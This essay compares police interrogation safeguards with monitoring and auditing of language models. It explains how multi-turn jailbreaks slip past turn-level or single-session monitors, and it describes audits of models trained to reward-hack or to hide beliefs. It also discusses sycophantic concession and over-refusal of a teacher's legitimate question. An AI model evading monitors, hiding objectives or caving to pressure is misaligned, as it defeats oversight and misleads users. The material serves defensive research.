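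A recording also preserves what a written report leaves out. In a second experiment, experienced officers interrogated innocent suspects in 32 secretly recorded sessions and then wrote reports, which often omitted tactics they had used. Compared with people who read a transcript, those who read a report thought the interrogation was less coercive and were more likely to judge the innocent suspect guilty.

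The officers weren't necessarily hiding anything, since people often remember what someone said but forget who said it. Kassin and colleagues cite interviewers in child abuse cases whose supposedly word-for-word notes credited children with details that the interviewers' own questions had prompted. They also cite James Trainum, a retired detective who obtained a confession from a woman later exonerated. When he watched the recording years later, he discovered that he had shown her the evidence that appeared in her confession.

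Some police object that suspects will stop talking if they know they are being recorded. To test this, researchers randomly assigned 122 real suspects in a small city to be told or not told that police would record their interrogations. None of those who were told refused to go on. They talked as much as the others and were as likely to confess, and their cases had similar outcomes 14 months later. A study of this size in one department can't rule out a small effect, but a large one would probably have shown up.

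Thirty American states now require police to record interrogations for some or all crimes, up from nine in 2010. Several of these laws cover only suspects in custody, so police can still question someone off camera before an arrest.

Recording doesn't guarantee that viewers will recognize pressure. Idaho police recorded the interrogations in which they gave Christopher Tapp false polygraph results, and he still went to prison. The camera angle also affects how viewers judge an interrogation. The psychologist Daniel Lassiter and his colleagues filmed mock interrogations with the camera on the suspect, the interrogator or both. Viewers who saw only the suspect thought the interrogation was less coercive than viewers who saw only the interrogator, apparently because people attribute events to whoever they are watching. Even trial judges showed this bias. Kassin and colleagues therefore recommend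 an angle that shows both people equally.

### What a monitor has to cover

For a language model, the equivalent of an uninterrupted recording is a monitor that covers the whole conversation, including the user's turns. A monitor that covers only the model's replies omits the user's pressure, just as a camera pointed only at the suspect omits the interrogator's, and one that covers only the user's messages omits what the model provided.

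Anthropic's earlier filters had this problem. One classifier checked incoming messages, and another checked the model's output without access to the conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) replaces them with a single "exchange classifier", which judges each part of the output in context, because some harmful answers seem harmless on their own.

Li and colleagues distinguish three levels at which a monitor can operate:

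| Level | What the monitor covers | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn | The latest message or reply | An openly harmful request | A request that builds up gradually |
| Session | One whole conversation | Escalation, or rewording after each refusal | A task split between conversations |
| Cross-session | Several linked conversations | Harmless-looking parts that add up to a harmful whole | Conversations it fails to link |

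Their experiments covered only attacks within a single conversation, so their case for cross-session monitoring rests on analysis of how attacks across several conversations work. That reasoning is still sound. If someone divides a prohibited task into five innocent questions and asks each in a new chat, a monitor that checks each chat separately won't detect the task.

A session-level monitor can act during a conversation by updating its risk estimate after each turn and triggering a closer check when the estimate passes a set level. Li and colleagues recommend testing how early such a monitor raises the alarm and how stable its decisions are, as well as whether it is eventually right.

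### How well conversation-level classifiers work

The best recent result comes from the security company Zscaler. Hu, Salih and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, built a classifier that first summarizes each turn separately and then analyzes how the turns relate to one another. They tested it on 14,038 conversations, of which 5,856 were attacks, and compared it with several alternatives:

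| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, given only the last four turns | 36.2% | 3.4% |
| The same turn summaries, simply averaged | 75.6% | 4.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 as a judge | 78.3% | 5.8% |
| The full classifier | 92.1% | 2.8% |

The comparison with averaging is the most informative because both versions start from the same kind of turn summaries. Analyzing the relations between turns caught about 16 more attacks in every 100 than averaging did and raised fewer false alarms. The classifier had the advantage of training on nearly 100,000 labeled conversations, some of them synthetic attacks of the same general types as those in the test. It also covers only the most recent 24 turns, so it would miss the start of a very slow escalation.

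Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, also found that conversation history helps detect attacks. Their detector compares a text with typical harmful and harmless examples. When they gave it one user message at a time, it flagged 51% of harmless conversations and missed 6.3% of attacks. With all the user's messages so far, it flagged 22% and missed 4.2%. The attackers in this test had disguised key words and spread their instructions over several messages, so a message often made little sense on its own. Even a 22% false alarm rate would make the detector unusable in an ordinary chat product.

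More conversation history can also make detection worse. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) tested a method that detects harmful requests using signals inside the model. The method pairs the user's text with the start of a compliant reply and calculates which changes to the model's internal settings would make that reply more likely. Harmful requests tend to call for similar changes, so the method scores each text by how closely its changes match those typical of harmful requests.

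The researchers adapted this method from single messages to conversations. They measured the chance that a randomly chosen attack would score higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation. That chance is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing.

| Attacks and harmless conversations compared | One message at a time | Three messages at a time | All messages together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written attacks, synthetic chats | Not reported | 0.98 | 0.98 |
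| Human-written attacks, real chats | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Successful automated attacks, real chats | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Human-written attacks, real chats, different model | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

The detector looked nearly perfect when the harmless conversations were tidy synthetic chats about cooking and travel, but it did much worse on real chats. An alarm threshold that flagged 8.7% of the synthetic chats flagged 90.9% of the real ones.

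The detector gave automated attacks that escalated gradually lower scores than ordinary conversations. Sheta and colleagues found that these attackers wrote in neutral, formal language, whereas real users can be emotional or bring up sensitive subjects. The detector also scored only the user's messages, while the harmful material usually appeared in the model's replies.

These results are consistent with the finding that history helps, because a detector can use history well or badly. Putting every message into one text can dilute a brief sign of danger with pages of harmless material. A classifier that keeps the turns separate and then compares them can avoid this. But the table doesn't support a general rule, since on the model in the last row the full history worked slightly better than any shorter stretch. Developers have to test a detector on the model they use and on conversations like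 those their users have.

Early warning is harder still. In *PSYCHOPASS*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) tried to predict which of 7,525 gradual attacks would succeed from how each conversation moved between topics. Their first score was 0.99 on the same scale, but nearly all of that came from length, because successful attacks stopped after 3.3 exchanges on average while failed ones ran to the limit of eight. When they compared only conversations cut to six exchanges, the score fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. Every conversation in the study was an attack, so the results don't show whether the method can tell an attacker from an ordinary user.

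### A hundred attacks in a million conversations

Attacks made up 42% of the conversations in the Zscaler test, but they are presumably much rarer in a product that millions of people use. This greatly changes what an alarm means. Suppose that 100 of every million conversations are attacks, and that a monitor catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations:

- True flags: 100 × 90% = 90
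- False flags: 999,900 × 1% ≈ 10,000

Fewer than 1 in 100 flagged conversations would be attacks, even though the monitor is right about 99% of the time. Weak screening interviews are dangerous for the same reason, since their errors send more innocent people into interrogation.

Lowering the false alarm rate helps more than catching the last few attacks. The table keeps detection at 90% and varies only the false alarm rate. The first row uses the rate that Hu and colleagues measured, and the last uses the refusal rate that *Constitutional Classifiers++* set for its system on a large collection of real chats.

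| Harmless conversations flagged | True flags | False flags | Flags that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8% | 90 | About 28,000 | 0.3% |
| 1% | 90 | About 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | About 1,000 | 8% |

The last row is optimistic, because a monitor that needs stronger evidence before raising an alarm will usually miss more attacks.

A second check can also help. If another reviewer, as accurate as the monitor, examined the 10,090 conversations flagged at the 1% rate, it would flag 81 attacks and about 100 harmless conversations. Nearly half of the remaining flags would be real attacks. This works only if the reviewer makes different mistakes from the monitor. If both mistake a novelist's crime scene for a plan, the second check won't remove that false alarm.

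A first flag is therefore enough to justify looking again, or having the model reconsider a reply before sending it, but it is weak grounds for closing someone's account and even weaker grounds for reporting them to the police.

### Privacy

A camera in an interrogation room mainly protects the person being questioned from the interrogators, whereas monitoring a chat product means a company watches its users, nearly all of whom have done nothing wrong.

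Monitoring becomes more intrusive as it covers more of a user's history. A man might ask a model about a rash on Monday, his debts on Wednesday and a divorce on Friday. A turn-level filter can process each message and discard it. A session-level monitor has to keep each conversation until it ends. A cross-session monitor has to link all three conversations to the same man, which means keeping a file on him.

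The conversations flagged by mistake may also be the ones people most want to keep private. Sheta and colleagues suggest that emotionally intense or sensitive chats can score higher than the polished messages of a skilled attacker. If employees read every flagged conversation in the example above, they would read about 10,000 innocent ones to find 90 attacks. If they read only those that passed the second check, they would read about 100 innocent ones to find 81 attacks.

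Companies can also reduce the intrusion by deleting text soon after scoring it, showing reviewers only the relevant part of a conversation, and linking conversations only to prevent the most serious harms. They should tell users what they monitor. The experiment with 122 suspects is a poor guide to how users would react, because a suspect in a police station has few alternatives. Someone who wanted to talk about suicidal thoughts could close the window, and that is a serious loss if the model would have encouraged them to get help.

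### Why warnings fail the innocent

A warning costs much less than a recording or an adviser, and it intrudes on nobody. Since *Miranda v. Arizona* in 1966, American police have had to tell suspects in custody that they may remain silent and have a lawyer, and that what they say can be used against them. About four in five suspects waive these rights.

Innocent people seem especially likely to waive their rights. In a 2004 experiment that Kassin and colleagues describe, some participants committed a mock theft and others did not. When an investigator asked them to waive their rights, 81% of the innocent participants agreed, compared with 36% of the guilty ones. Most of the innocent participants explained that they had done nothing wrong and had nothing to hide.

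Misunderstanding the warning adds to the problem. In one survey, 46% of people wrongly thought that police couldn't use a statement if the suspect had asked to speak off the record. People also understand the warning less well after being accused, when they need it, and they waive their rights more readily when the questioner treats it as a formality. But better wording wouldn't help someone who understands the warning and thinks it is meant for criminals.

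The nearest equivalent for a model is a standing instruction to resist pressure, such as "don't change your answer unless the user gives you a new reason". Its advantage over a spoken warning is that it stays in the context for as long as the software keeps it there. But it works only if the model detects the situation it describes. In Luke and Alceste's experiments, a warning about leniency corrected people's expectations after an open promise but not after minimization. Similarly, an instruction may help a model resist a user who shouts and threatens but not one who asks for slightly more each time.

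An instruction also gives the model no information about who is right. Suppose users dispute 100 of a model's answers, 30 of which are wrong. If the instruction makes the model stand firm every time, it preserves the 30 mistakes along with the 70 correct answers. Developers should therefore test such an instruction with users who are right and users who are wrong, both at the start of conversations and late in long ones.

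### Advisers and fresh-context review

An adviser can notice things the suspect misses. In the United Kingdom, police must bring in an appropriate adult for anyone under 18 and for adults with a mental health condition. This person must be independent of the police and looks after the suspect's rights and welfare. A defense lawyer has a separate job and may not also serve as the appropriate adult. Kassin and colleagues want American states to require a lawyer when police interrogate young and vulnerable suspects, along with an appropriate adult where needed. They are less hopeful about parents, who often don't know enough about the law to protect their children.

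An adviser needs the facts as well as good intentions. Joseph Buffey was 19 when he confessed to a sexual assault and robbery in West Virginia. DNA tests had excluded him, but the prosecutor didn't tell his lawyer, who advised him to plead guilty, and Buffey did.

When a lawyer gets involved also matters. Researchers gave practicing defense lawyers a hypothetical case with weak evidence. Only 3% advised a plea deal when the client had not confessed, but 39% did when the jury would hear a confession. This advice may well have been sensible, since juries tend to believe confessions. But it shows how little a lawyer can do for someone who has already confessed, compared with a lawyer who is there when the questioning starts.

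For a model, the adviser could be another model or a person who took no part in the conversation and checks a reply before the user receives it, a process called fresh-context review. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment on city latitudes, the model was more willing to change an answer credited to another model than one labeled as its own. This gives some reason to expect such a review to help, since a reviewer would presumably be more willing to reject an earlier concession, though its changes would not necessarily be correct.

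The closest direct measurement comes from the test by Hu and colleagues, where Claude Opus 4.7, acting as a judge, missed about one attack in five. It had to decide whether a conversation was an attack, which is a different task from deciding whether a particular reply should go out. A reviewer also can't supply knowledge it lacks. If a puzzle is too hard for a model, a second copy will probably fail on it too, unless it has more time to reason or a tool for checking the answer.

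The information a reviewer sees matters as much as the choice of reviewer. Fingerprint examiners, for example, have changed earlier judgments after learning that the suspect had confessed. Kassin and colleagues therefore recommend that police keep confessions from examiners and witnesses until they have given their own judgments. A reviewer who starts by reading forty turns of a persuasive conversation that ends with the model's agreement is in much the same position as an examiner who has heard about the confession.

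Suppose a woman has spent an afternoon discussing her plan for a café with a model, which now tells her the plan can hardly fail. A reviewer could first write its own appraisal from only the plan, the figures and her question. If the reviewer is much less optimistic than the model, it could then read the conversation to find out why. The model's optimism may be justified if she mentioned that the landlord had halved the rent. If the conversation became warmer but added no new facts, the model should revise its answer.

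This order wouldn't work for an attack that is visible only in the sequence of requests, because the final request may look harmless by itself. To see the escalation, the reviewer has to read the whole conversation and accept the risk of being influenced by it.

### Evidence that questioning hasn't contaminated

A detailed confession can be false. In 1964, New York detectives questioned George Whitmore, a 19-year-old, for 26 hours and produced a 61-page confession to two murders and other crimes. It contained accurate details that the public did not know. But on the day of the murders, Whitmore was in New Jersey watching Martin Luther King's "I Have a Dream" speech on television.

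Details of the crime that were never made public appear in nearly all the confessions that DNA has disproved, and they can keep an innocent person from proving his innocence. A Pennsylvania court refused Bruce Godschalk a DNA test partly because his confession contained such details about the rapes. When he finally got the test, it cleared him.

If police already knew a detail, its presence in a confession may show only that it came up during questioning. Mistaken details can reveal this, as when Bladimil Arroyo confessed to stabbing a man in New York. His confession matched the police theory at the time, but the victim had been shot. A detail that police did not know and could check afterwards, such as where the suspect hid the weapon, is better corroboration. The check must still be independent. Most false confessions in known wrongful convictions came with other faulty evidence, and some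 of it was faulty because witnesses or examiners knew about the confession.

A model's records can become contaminated in a similar way. Suppose an assistant handles payments for a small firm, and someone claiming to be a supplier writes that the supplier's bank details have changed. The assistant saves the new account number in its notes. A week later, an invoice arrives with the same number. The assistant takes the match as confirmation and sends the money to a thief.

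The match was worthless because both numbers came from the same person. A real check would need a source that this person could not have influenced, such as the phone number the firm had on file before the message arrived. The assistant should also save the claim with its origin, as "someone claiming to be the supplier gave this number, unconfirmed", so that the note isn't later mistaken for evidence. If nobody answers the phone, the payment can wait until someone does.

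## Safeguards that limit the questioning: time, deception and interview method

Advisers and recordings change the questioning itself very little. Other reforms limit how long police may question a suspect, what they may tell him and how they may ask. Similar limits are possible for models, but a limit that keeps a model from giving in to a mistaken user may also keep it from accepting a correction.

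### Rest, breaks and permission to continue

*PACE Code C* (2023) governs detention in England and Wales under the 1984 Act. A suspect must have at least eight continuous hours of rest in any 24, normally at night, without questioning, travel or other interruptions from the investigation. Police should also offer a refreshment break about every two hours. Officers can delay a break or interrupt the rest if they have reasonable grounds to think that keeping to the rule would endanger people, delay the suspect's release or "otherwise prejudice the outcome of the investigation". An officer could stretch the last exception to cover a suspect who seems close to confessing, though the interview record must give the reason for any delayed break.

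The code also requires officers to stop questioning a suspect who has not been charged once they have put all the relevant questions, allowed for an innocent explanation, considered the other evidence, and concluded that there is enough evidence for a realistic prospect of conviction. This rule does little to protect an innocent suspect with no real evidence against him, because the police may never have enough. His main protection is the limit on detention. An officer must approve holding him without charge beyond 24 hours, and a magistrates' court must approve holding him beyond 36.

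Kassin and colleagues want American police departments to consider setting their own time limits on questioning, which detectives could exceed only with a supervisor's permission, renewed at regular intervals. Breaks and time in custody before the questioning would count toward the limit. The researchers don't propose a number of hours. Proven false confessions tended to follow very long interrogations, and a night without sleep made innocent students more likely to sign a confession, but the evidence doesn't show where a limit should fall. A supervisor who shares the detective's certainty that the suspect is guilty may also approve every extension.

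Legal protections can also weaken over time. Hardcastle, Paul and Cape (2026) argue in *Keeping pace?* that suspects in England and Wales are in a weaker position than when the Act came into force 40 years ago, partly because of later legislation and changes in the role of custody officers.

### Microsoft's limit on Bing

In February 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. After the first week, Microsoft reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or out of keeping with its intended tone. The company then limited users to five exchanges per session and 50 per day, and cleared the context after each session. (Microsoft counted a question and its reply together as one turn.)

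Microsoft announced the limit in *The new Bing & Edge*, which said that very long sessions could confuse the underlying model and that the vast majority of users found their answers within five exchanges. Many people still objected. About a week later, the company raised the limits to six exchanges per session and 60 per day, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*.

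The cap prevented 15-question sessions, but the notice gives no figures on whether replies improved. Later research suggests that a limit of five exchanges would do little to stop models giving in. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, most of the lasting concessions came when the user first pressed the claim, and only 6.6% came as late as the third attempt. Every conversation in that experiment would have fitted within Microsoft's limit. Many of the gradual attacks that Ozmen and Majumdar studied would have fitted too, since the successful ones took 3.3 exchanges on average. The limit would also have prevented users from correcting a mistake they noticed in the fifth reply.

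An attacker can also start a new session, which may make the next request more likely to succeed because it clears any earlier refusal from the context. Jordan found that an earlier refusal made five of nine models less likely to grant the next request.

Requiring a supervisor's permission is a better precedent than a fixed cap. The software could run a fresh-context review every 20 exchanges, say, or whenever the subject became dangerous, instead of ending the conversation. Most users would never notice. Someone who had spent three hours fixing a spreadsheet could carry on, while a conversation that had moved from household chemicals towards poisons would be reviewed.

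### What a reset loses

Clearing the context removes correct information along with false claims and mistaken concessions. Suppose a man mentions that he takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and twenty messages later asks what to take for a sore knee. If the context was cleared in between, the model might suggest ibuprofen, which can cause dangerous bleeding in people on warfarin. A reset also erases the user's valid corrections. If he had explained that his local train no longer runs on Sundays, the model might recommend that train again.

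The software can carry a summary into the new conversation, but the summary can turn "the user says his manager approved this" into "his manager approved this". A careful summary would keep the user's facts and conditions, note where each came from, and leave out the model's own verdicts so that the model had to judge again. For example, it would keep a user's mention of warfarin but omit the model's inflated opinion of a business plan.

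Another option, which addresses incremental commitment, is to leave the conversation intact and ask whether the model would grant the latest request if it had come first. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, GPT-4o granted harmful requests far more often when the user built up to them than when the user asked once. It might have refused many of these requests if it had judged them as it would an opening message.

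The benefit would probably be smaller in practice, because the last message in an attack may not spell out what the user wants. A message such as "now do the same for the second one" is unclear on its own, so a reviewer would first have to restate the request in full. A reviewer who judges each request separately would also miss a harmful task that someone has divided into harmless parts.

It can also wrongly block honest requests. A letter demanding money from a named person might look like extortion by itself, but like debt collection once the user has shared the unpaid invoice. If a model is about to grant something it would have refused at the start, it should be able to identify a new fact that justifies the change, and ten friendly exchanges don't count as one. The invoice could count, even though someone might forge one.

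### Bans on lying and on hints of leniency

Section 136a of the German Code of Criminal Procedure forbids deception, induced fatigue, and offers of any advantage that the law doesn't provide for, according to the English translation published by the legal information service juris. Courts may not use a statement obtained by these methods, even if the accused agrees to its use. Otherwise, investigators could try to make the statement admissible by pressing the suspect for one more agreement.

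In England and Wales, Code C forbids oppressive questioning and forbids interviewers to volunteer what the police will do if a suspect answers, makes a statement or refuses. They may explain if the suspect asks, provided the proposed action is proper. A detective therefore can't hint, unprompted, that talking will get the suspect home sooner. The rule is harder to apply to a moral excuse, such as saying that anyone might have done the same, because the excuse doesn't mention police action.

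Kassin and colleagues list bans on false evidence ploys in England, Germany, Spain, New Zealand, Australia, Japan, Taiwan and all the Nordic countries. In the United States, the Supreme Court's 1969 ruling still permits these ploys, but some states have begun to protect minors, including Oregon and Illinois, which acted in the same week of July 2021. The Oregon law bans false promises of leniency and false claims about evidence when police question anyone under 18, according to the Innocence Project's *Oregon Deception Bill is Signed into Law* (2021). The Illinois law took effect in January 2022 and bans the same tactics, according to the Press Herald's *Illinois is first state to ban police from lying to minors* (2021).

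By early 2025, eight more states had passed similar laws: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Delaware, Indiana, Minnesota, Nevada and Utah. KBIA's *It's legal for police to use deception in interrogations* (2024) describes a campaign to extend the protection to adults. Kassin and colleagues agree that the protection should cover everyone, because false evidence also affects adults, though less than children. They want courts to exclude any confession that follows a false evidence ploy.

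They are more cautious about minimization. They don't object to interrogators telling suspects that they are good people or will feel better after confessing. But if an interrogator suggests that the crime was an accident, self-defense or a response to provocation, they want courts to treat the implied promise of leniency as a real one. This distinction is sensible because those excuses can change a person's legal guilt as well as how bad the act sounds.

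The case for these bans comes from known false confessions, basic psychology and experiments on the tactics, not from a comparison of false confessions before and after a ban.

Kassin and colleagues add that false evidence affects a suspect in the same way whether or not the investigator believes it. A detective who trusts a faulty laboratory report can do as much damage as one who invents one. Similarly, a user who misremembers a doctor's instructions can mislead a model as badly as one who makes them up. So even if a company could stop people from lying to its model, the model would still need a rule about which claims to accept.

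### Which claims a model should credit

The German rule protects even a suspect who believes the lie, because it makes the resulting statement unusable in court. Software can similarly limit the effect of a model's mistaken agreement. For example, a pharmacy's AI assistant could open patient records only for someone logged in as a pharmacist. A user without that login might convince the model that she was the pharmacist, but she would still get no records, because the model's opinion doesn't affect access.

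Many users make claims about themselves that no login confirms, and the model can then consider what would happen if the claim were false. If a woman says she is a nurse and asks for the maximum daily dose of paracetamol, the model can tell her, because the dose is printed on the packet and anyone may need to know it. If she asks how to hide medicine in a patient's food and she isn't a nurse, the answer could help her poison someone. Some care homes do hide medicine in food lawfully, under a plan agreed with a doctor, but the model can't check that such a plan exists. It could explain who has to approve the plan and suggest that she ask the pharmacist how to give the medicine safely.

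Developers' published guidelines contain rules of this kind. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude tells the model to be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. It also calls for more caution towards instructions that would unlock behavior than towards those that would restrict it. This asymmetry makes sense because wrongly accepting a request to be more careful usually does little harm. The constitution also tells Claude to keep to a short list of absolute prohibitions even when an argument for crossing them seems plausible. OpenAI's Model Spec, the equivalent document for its models, says that the facts in an answer to an objective question should not depend on how the user phrases the question.

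These documents state how the companies want their models to behave, which may differ from what the models do. Heaton got ChatGPT to endorse a finding from an OpenAI investigation that never took place. A fair test of such rules would also include true claims, because a model that rejected every claim would never be deceived but would also fail users who tell the truth, such as a real nurse.

### PEACE and the Méndez Principles

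Police in England and Wales adopted the PEACE interview method in the early 1990s. In the first stage, planning and preparation, the interviewer works out what information the investigation needs. They then engage the suspect and explain how the interview will work. Next they ask for an account in the suspect's own words, clarify it, and challenge it where it conflicts with the evidence. The last stages are closure, in which the interviewer reviews the account with the suspect, and evaluation of what the interview has added. The interviewer aims throughout to gather information, whether or not it includes a confession.

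The Méndez Principles, published in 2021, promote this approach internationally. They are named after Juan Méndez, a former United Nations special rapporteur on torture. They call for interviewing based on science, law and ethics, with legal safeguards, attention to vulnerable people, specialist training and accountable institutions. They aren't a treaty, so countries can choose whether to follow them.

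Kassin and colleagues describe how an interviewer can use genuine evidence without accusing anyone. Suppose a camera filmed a man entering a shop. The interviewer first asks where he was that evening, without mentioning the film. If he says he was at home, the interviewer can ask him to explain the discrepancy. If he says he went to the shop to buy milk, the film supports his account. If the interviewer had started with the film, a guilty man could have invented the story about buying milk to fit it.

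The experiments that Catlin and colleagues pooled favor information-gathering interviews over accusatory questioning. But most participants were students, and the experiments used short scripts, not full PEACE interviews by trained officers. Besides adopting PEACE, England and Wales introduced recording, rest periods and stronger rights to legal advice, so a fall in false confessions there would not show how much PEACE contributed.

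PEACE is now standard in the United Kingdom, Norway, Australia and New Zealand. The United States has been slower to change, but the federal center that trains investigators from more than 100 agencies has rebuilt its basic course around science-based interviewing.

### When auditors question a model

Researchers also interview models, often to find out whether training has given them hidden goals or habits. Some models admit to things that aren't true. In June 2026, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, reported the results of asking three models about four traits that none of them had been trained to have. Cooney and colleagues work at the UK AI Security Institute. They put 40 questions about each trait to each model and counted the false admissions:

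| Trait | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing citations about AI safety | 8 (20.0%) | 1 (2.5%) | 1 (2.5%) |
| Dodging requests that could harm animals | 8 (20.0%) | 0 | 1 (2.5%) |
| Giving some users overly positive feedback | 8 (20.0%) | 0 | 1 (2.5%) |
| Promoting itself over other models | 7 (17.5%) | 0 | 1 (2.5%) |

Some of the admissions may be partly true, since many models occasionally invent a citation without special training. That can't explain why, in another set of yes-or-no questions, Llama answered yes to "Do you have a hidden objective?" and no to "Do you have a secret objective?"

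Cooney and colleagues put the same questions to a version of Llama that did have a hidden objective, because researchers had trained it to exploit flaws in the software that scores a model's replies. By their labels, yes was the correct answer to 11 of the questions for this version and the wrong answer for ordinary Llama. The trained version answered yes to three of them, and ordinary Llama to four. The diagnosticity of an admission was therefore:

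27% ÷ 36% = 0.75

A ratio below 1 means that the model with nothing to admit made admissions more often. With only 11 questions, the difference between three and four means little, but there is no sign that an admission was useful evidence.

Llama gave these answers without being pressed, so they resemble Yield on Gudjonsson's test, the number of false suggestions a person accepts before any criticism, more than Shift. On 11 questions about deliberately underperforming in tests, Llama 3.3 70B made three false admissions and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B made six, while Gemma 3 27B and two of OpenAI's open models made none. Researchers have built many of their test models on Llama 3.3 70B, so its unreliable answers could have distorted earlier research on auditing.

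PEACE suggests a better order for an audit. To check for overly positive feedback, an auditor could first have the model review the same mediocre essay for several users. The auditor could then ask how the model decides what to say in a review, without naming the suspected habit, and compare its account with the reviews. The auditor would ask directly about overly positive feedback last, and the reviews would be evidence whatever the model answered.

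Control questions also help. Cooney and colleagues trained some models to act on a hidden belief about the user's gender and to deny having it. They asked these models about the user's gender and about traits the models had no hidden belief about, such as age or hair color. If a model also admits to a hidden belief about hair color, its admission about gender is weak evidence. These safeguards need testing too, since an open question might lead a model to invent a longer story.

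Ordinary users can apply the same idea. Yang and colleagues recommend asking a question without suggesting an answer, or asking the model to compare several answers without saying which one the user prefers. A man whose car grinds when he brakes could ask what causes the noise, and only then mention that he suspects the wheel bearing. This advice is a reasonable inference from their results, but they didn't test it directly. Their users always began with a neutral question and then pushed a particular answer, and no comparison group asked a neutral follow-up.

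### Giving way when the user is right

Any of these limits could look successful in a test where the user is always wrong. For questions with a known answer, Yang and colleagues had users push only wrong answers, so their experiment can't show whether a model that held firm would also have accepted a correction.

Aamir and Bin Adil tested two small models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family. When the user objected to a right answer, the models switched to a wrong one 41.8% and 43.1% of the time. When the user objected in the same way to a wrong answer, they switched to the right one only 12.5% and 14.0% of the time. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a model leaving a right answer can choose any of several wrong ones, while a model leaving a wrong answer has to find the single right one.

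Even so, these models would often have done better to ignore the objections. If the Qwen model starts out right with probability p, objections do as much good as harm when:

41.8% × p = 12.5% × (1 − p), so p = 12.5 ÷ 54.3 = 23%

Above 23%, ignoring every objection would make it more accurate. The threshold for the Llama model is about 25%. But real users presumably object more often when an answer is wrong, and many give a reason, so a model that ignored them would do worse than this calculation implies.

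*Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) uses signal detection theory to separate good judgment from mere stubbornness. The user presses a wrong answer on one set of questions and the right answer on another. The theory treats each decision as a comparison between how convinced the model is that the user is right and how much conviction it needs before it concedes. Sensitivity measures how well its conviction distinguishes users who are right from users who are wrong. The threshold measures its reluctance to concede. Both come from two rates: H, how often the model concedes when the user is right, and F, how often it concedes when the user is wrong. The function z converts each rate into a position on a bell curve:

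sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

threshold = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Three invented models show why the distinction matters:

| Model | Concedes when user is right | Concedes when user is wrong | Sensitivity | Threshold | H ÷ F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84% | 50% | 1 | −0.5 | 1.7 |
| More stubborn | 50% | 16% | 1 | 0.5 | 3.1 |
| Better judge | 84% | 16% | 2 | 0 | 5.3 |

The ratio in the last column is the equivalent of diagnosticity. It nearly doubles for the stubborn model, although that model is no better at recognizing when the user is right. A developer who looked only at this ratio could mistake stubbornness for better judgment.

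The same calculation makes the cheating experiment by Russano and colleagues harder to interpret. Sensitivity was about 1.5 when the experimenter used neither tactic and 1.8 with minimization, even though minimization lowered diagnosticity. The groups were too small to show that minimization separated the guilty from the innocent any better, and its main effect may have been to make everyone more willing to confess. That is still a good reason to restrict it if convicting an innocent person is much worse than failing to get a confession from a guilty one. A model's threshold for conceding should likewise depend on how much harm a mistake would do, so the model can concede more readily about the year a film came out than about a dose of medicine.

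*Correction or Manipulation?* assumes that stronger pressure changes only the threshold, because insistence gives the model no new way to tell who is right. This is plausible when a user repeats a claim or says the matter is urgent, but not when the user adds a good argument.

A simple instruction may not change how often a model gives up correct answers or corrects wrong ones. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) tested an instruction telling Qwen3-4B, a very small model, not to change its answer without a reason. With the instruction, the model gave up correct answers 7.3% of the time, down from 7.9%, and corrected wrong ones 14.2% of the time, up from 13.4%. Neither change was large enough to count as an effect. The replies were at most 96 tokens, roughly 70 words, which left little room to look for a reason.

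That lack of room to reason may be the more important problem. When models had to reply briefly, a single tendency governed both behaviors, so making them less likely to abandon right answers also made them less likely to correct wrong ones. With more room to reason, the two behaviors were no longer linked in this way, and self-correction became the larger effect in most settings tested. The study used models with at most 8 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions and a single objection that contained no information, so larger models in real conversations may differ. Still, its findings are consistent with those of Yang and colleagues, whose two reasoning models stopped conceding on hard puzzles because they could solve them.

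Training could also help, but Huang and Cai found that its later stages made some models more likely to give way and others less. Examples in which the insistent user is always wrong could teach a model never to change its mind. Developers would need to include equally insistent users who are right, some of them late in long conversations. They would then need to report how often the model gives way to each kind of user in conversations it had not seen in training.

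Refusals need the same treatment. Suppose a history teacher asks how plague spread through medieval cities, and a model refuses because it mistakes the question for one about biological weapons. She asks again, explaining that she is preparing a lesson on the Black Death. The model should now answer, as it should have the first time. A test that included only attackers would favor a model that refused her both times.
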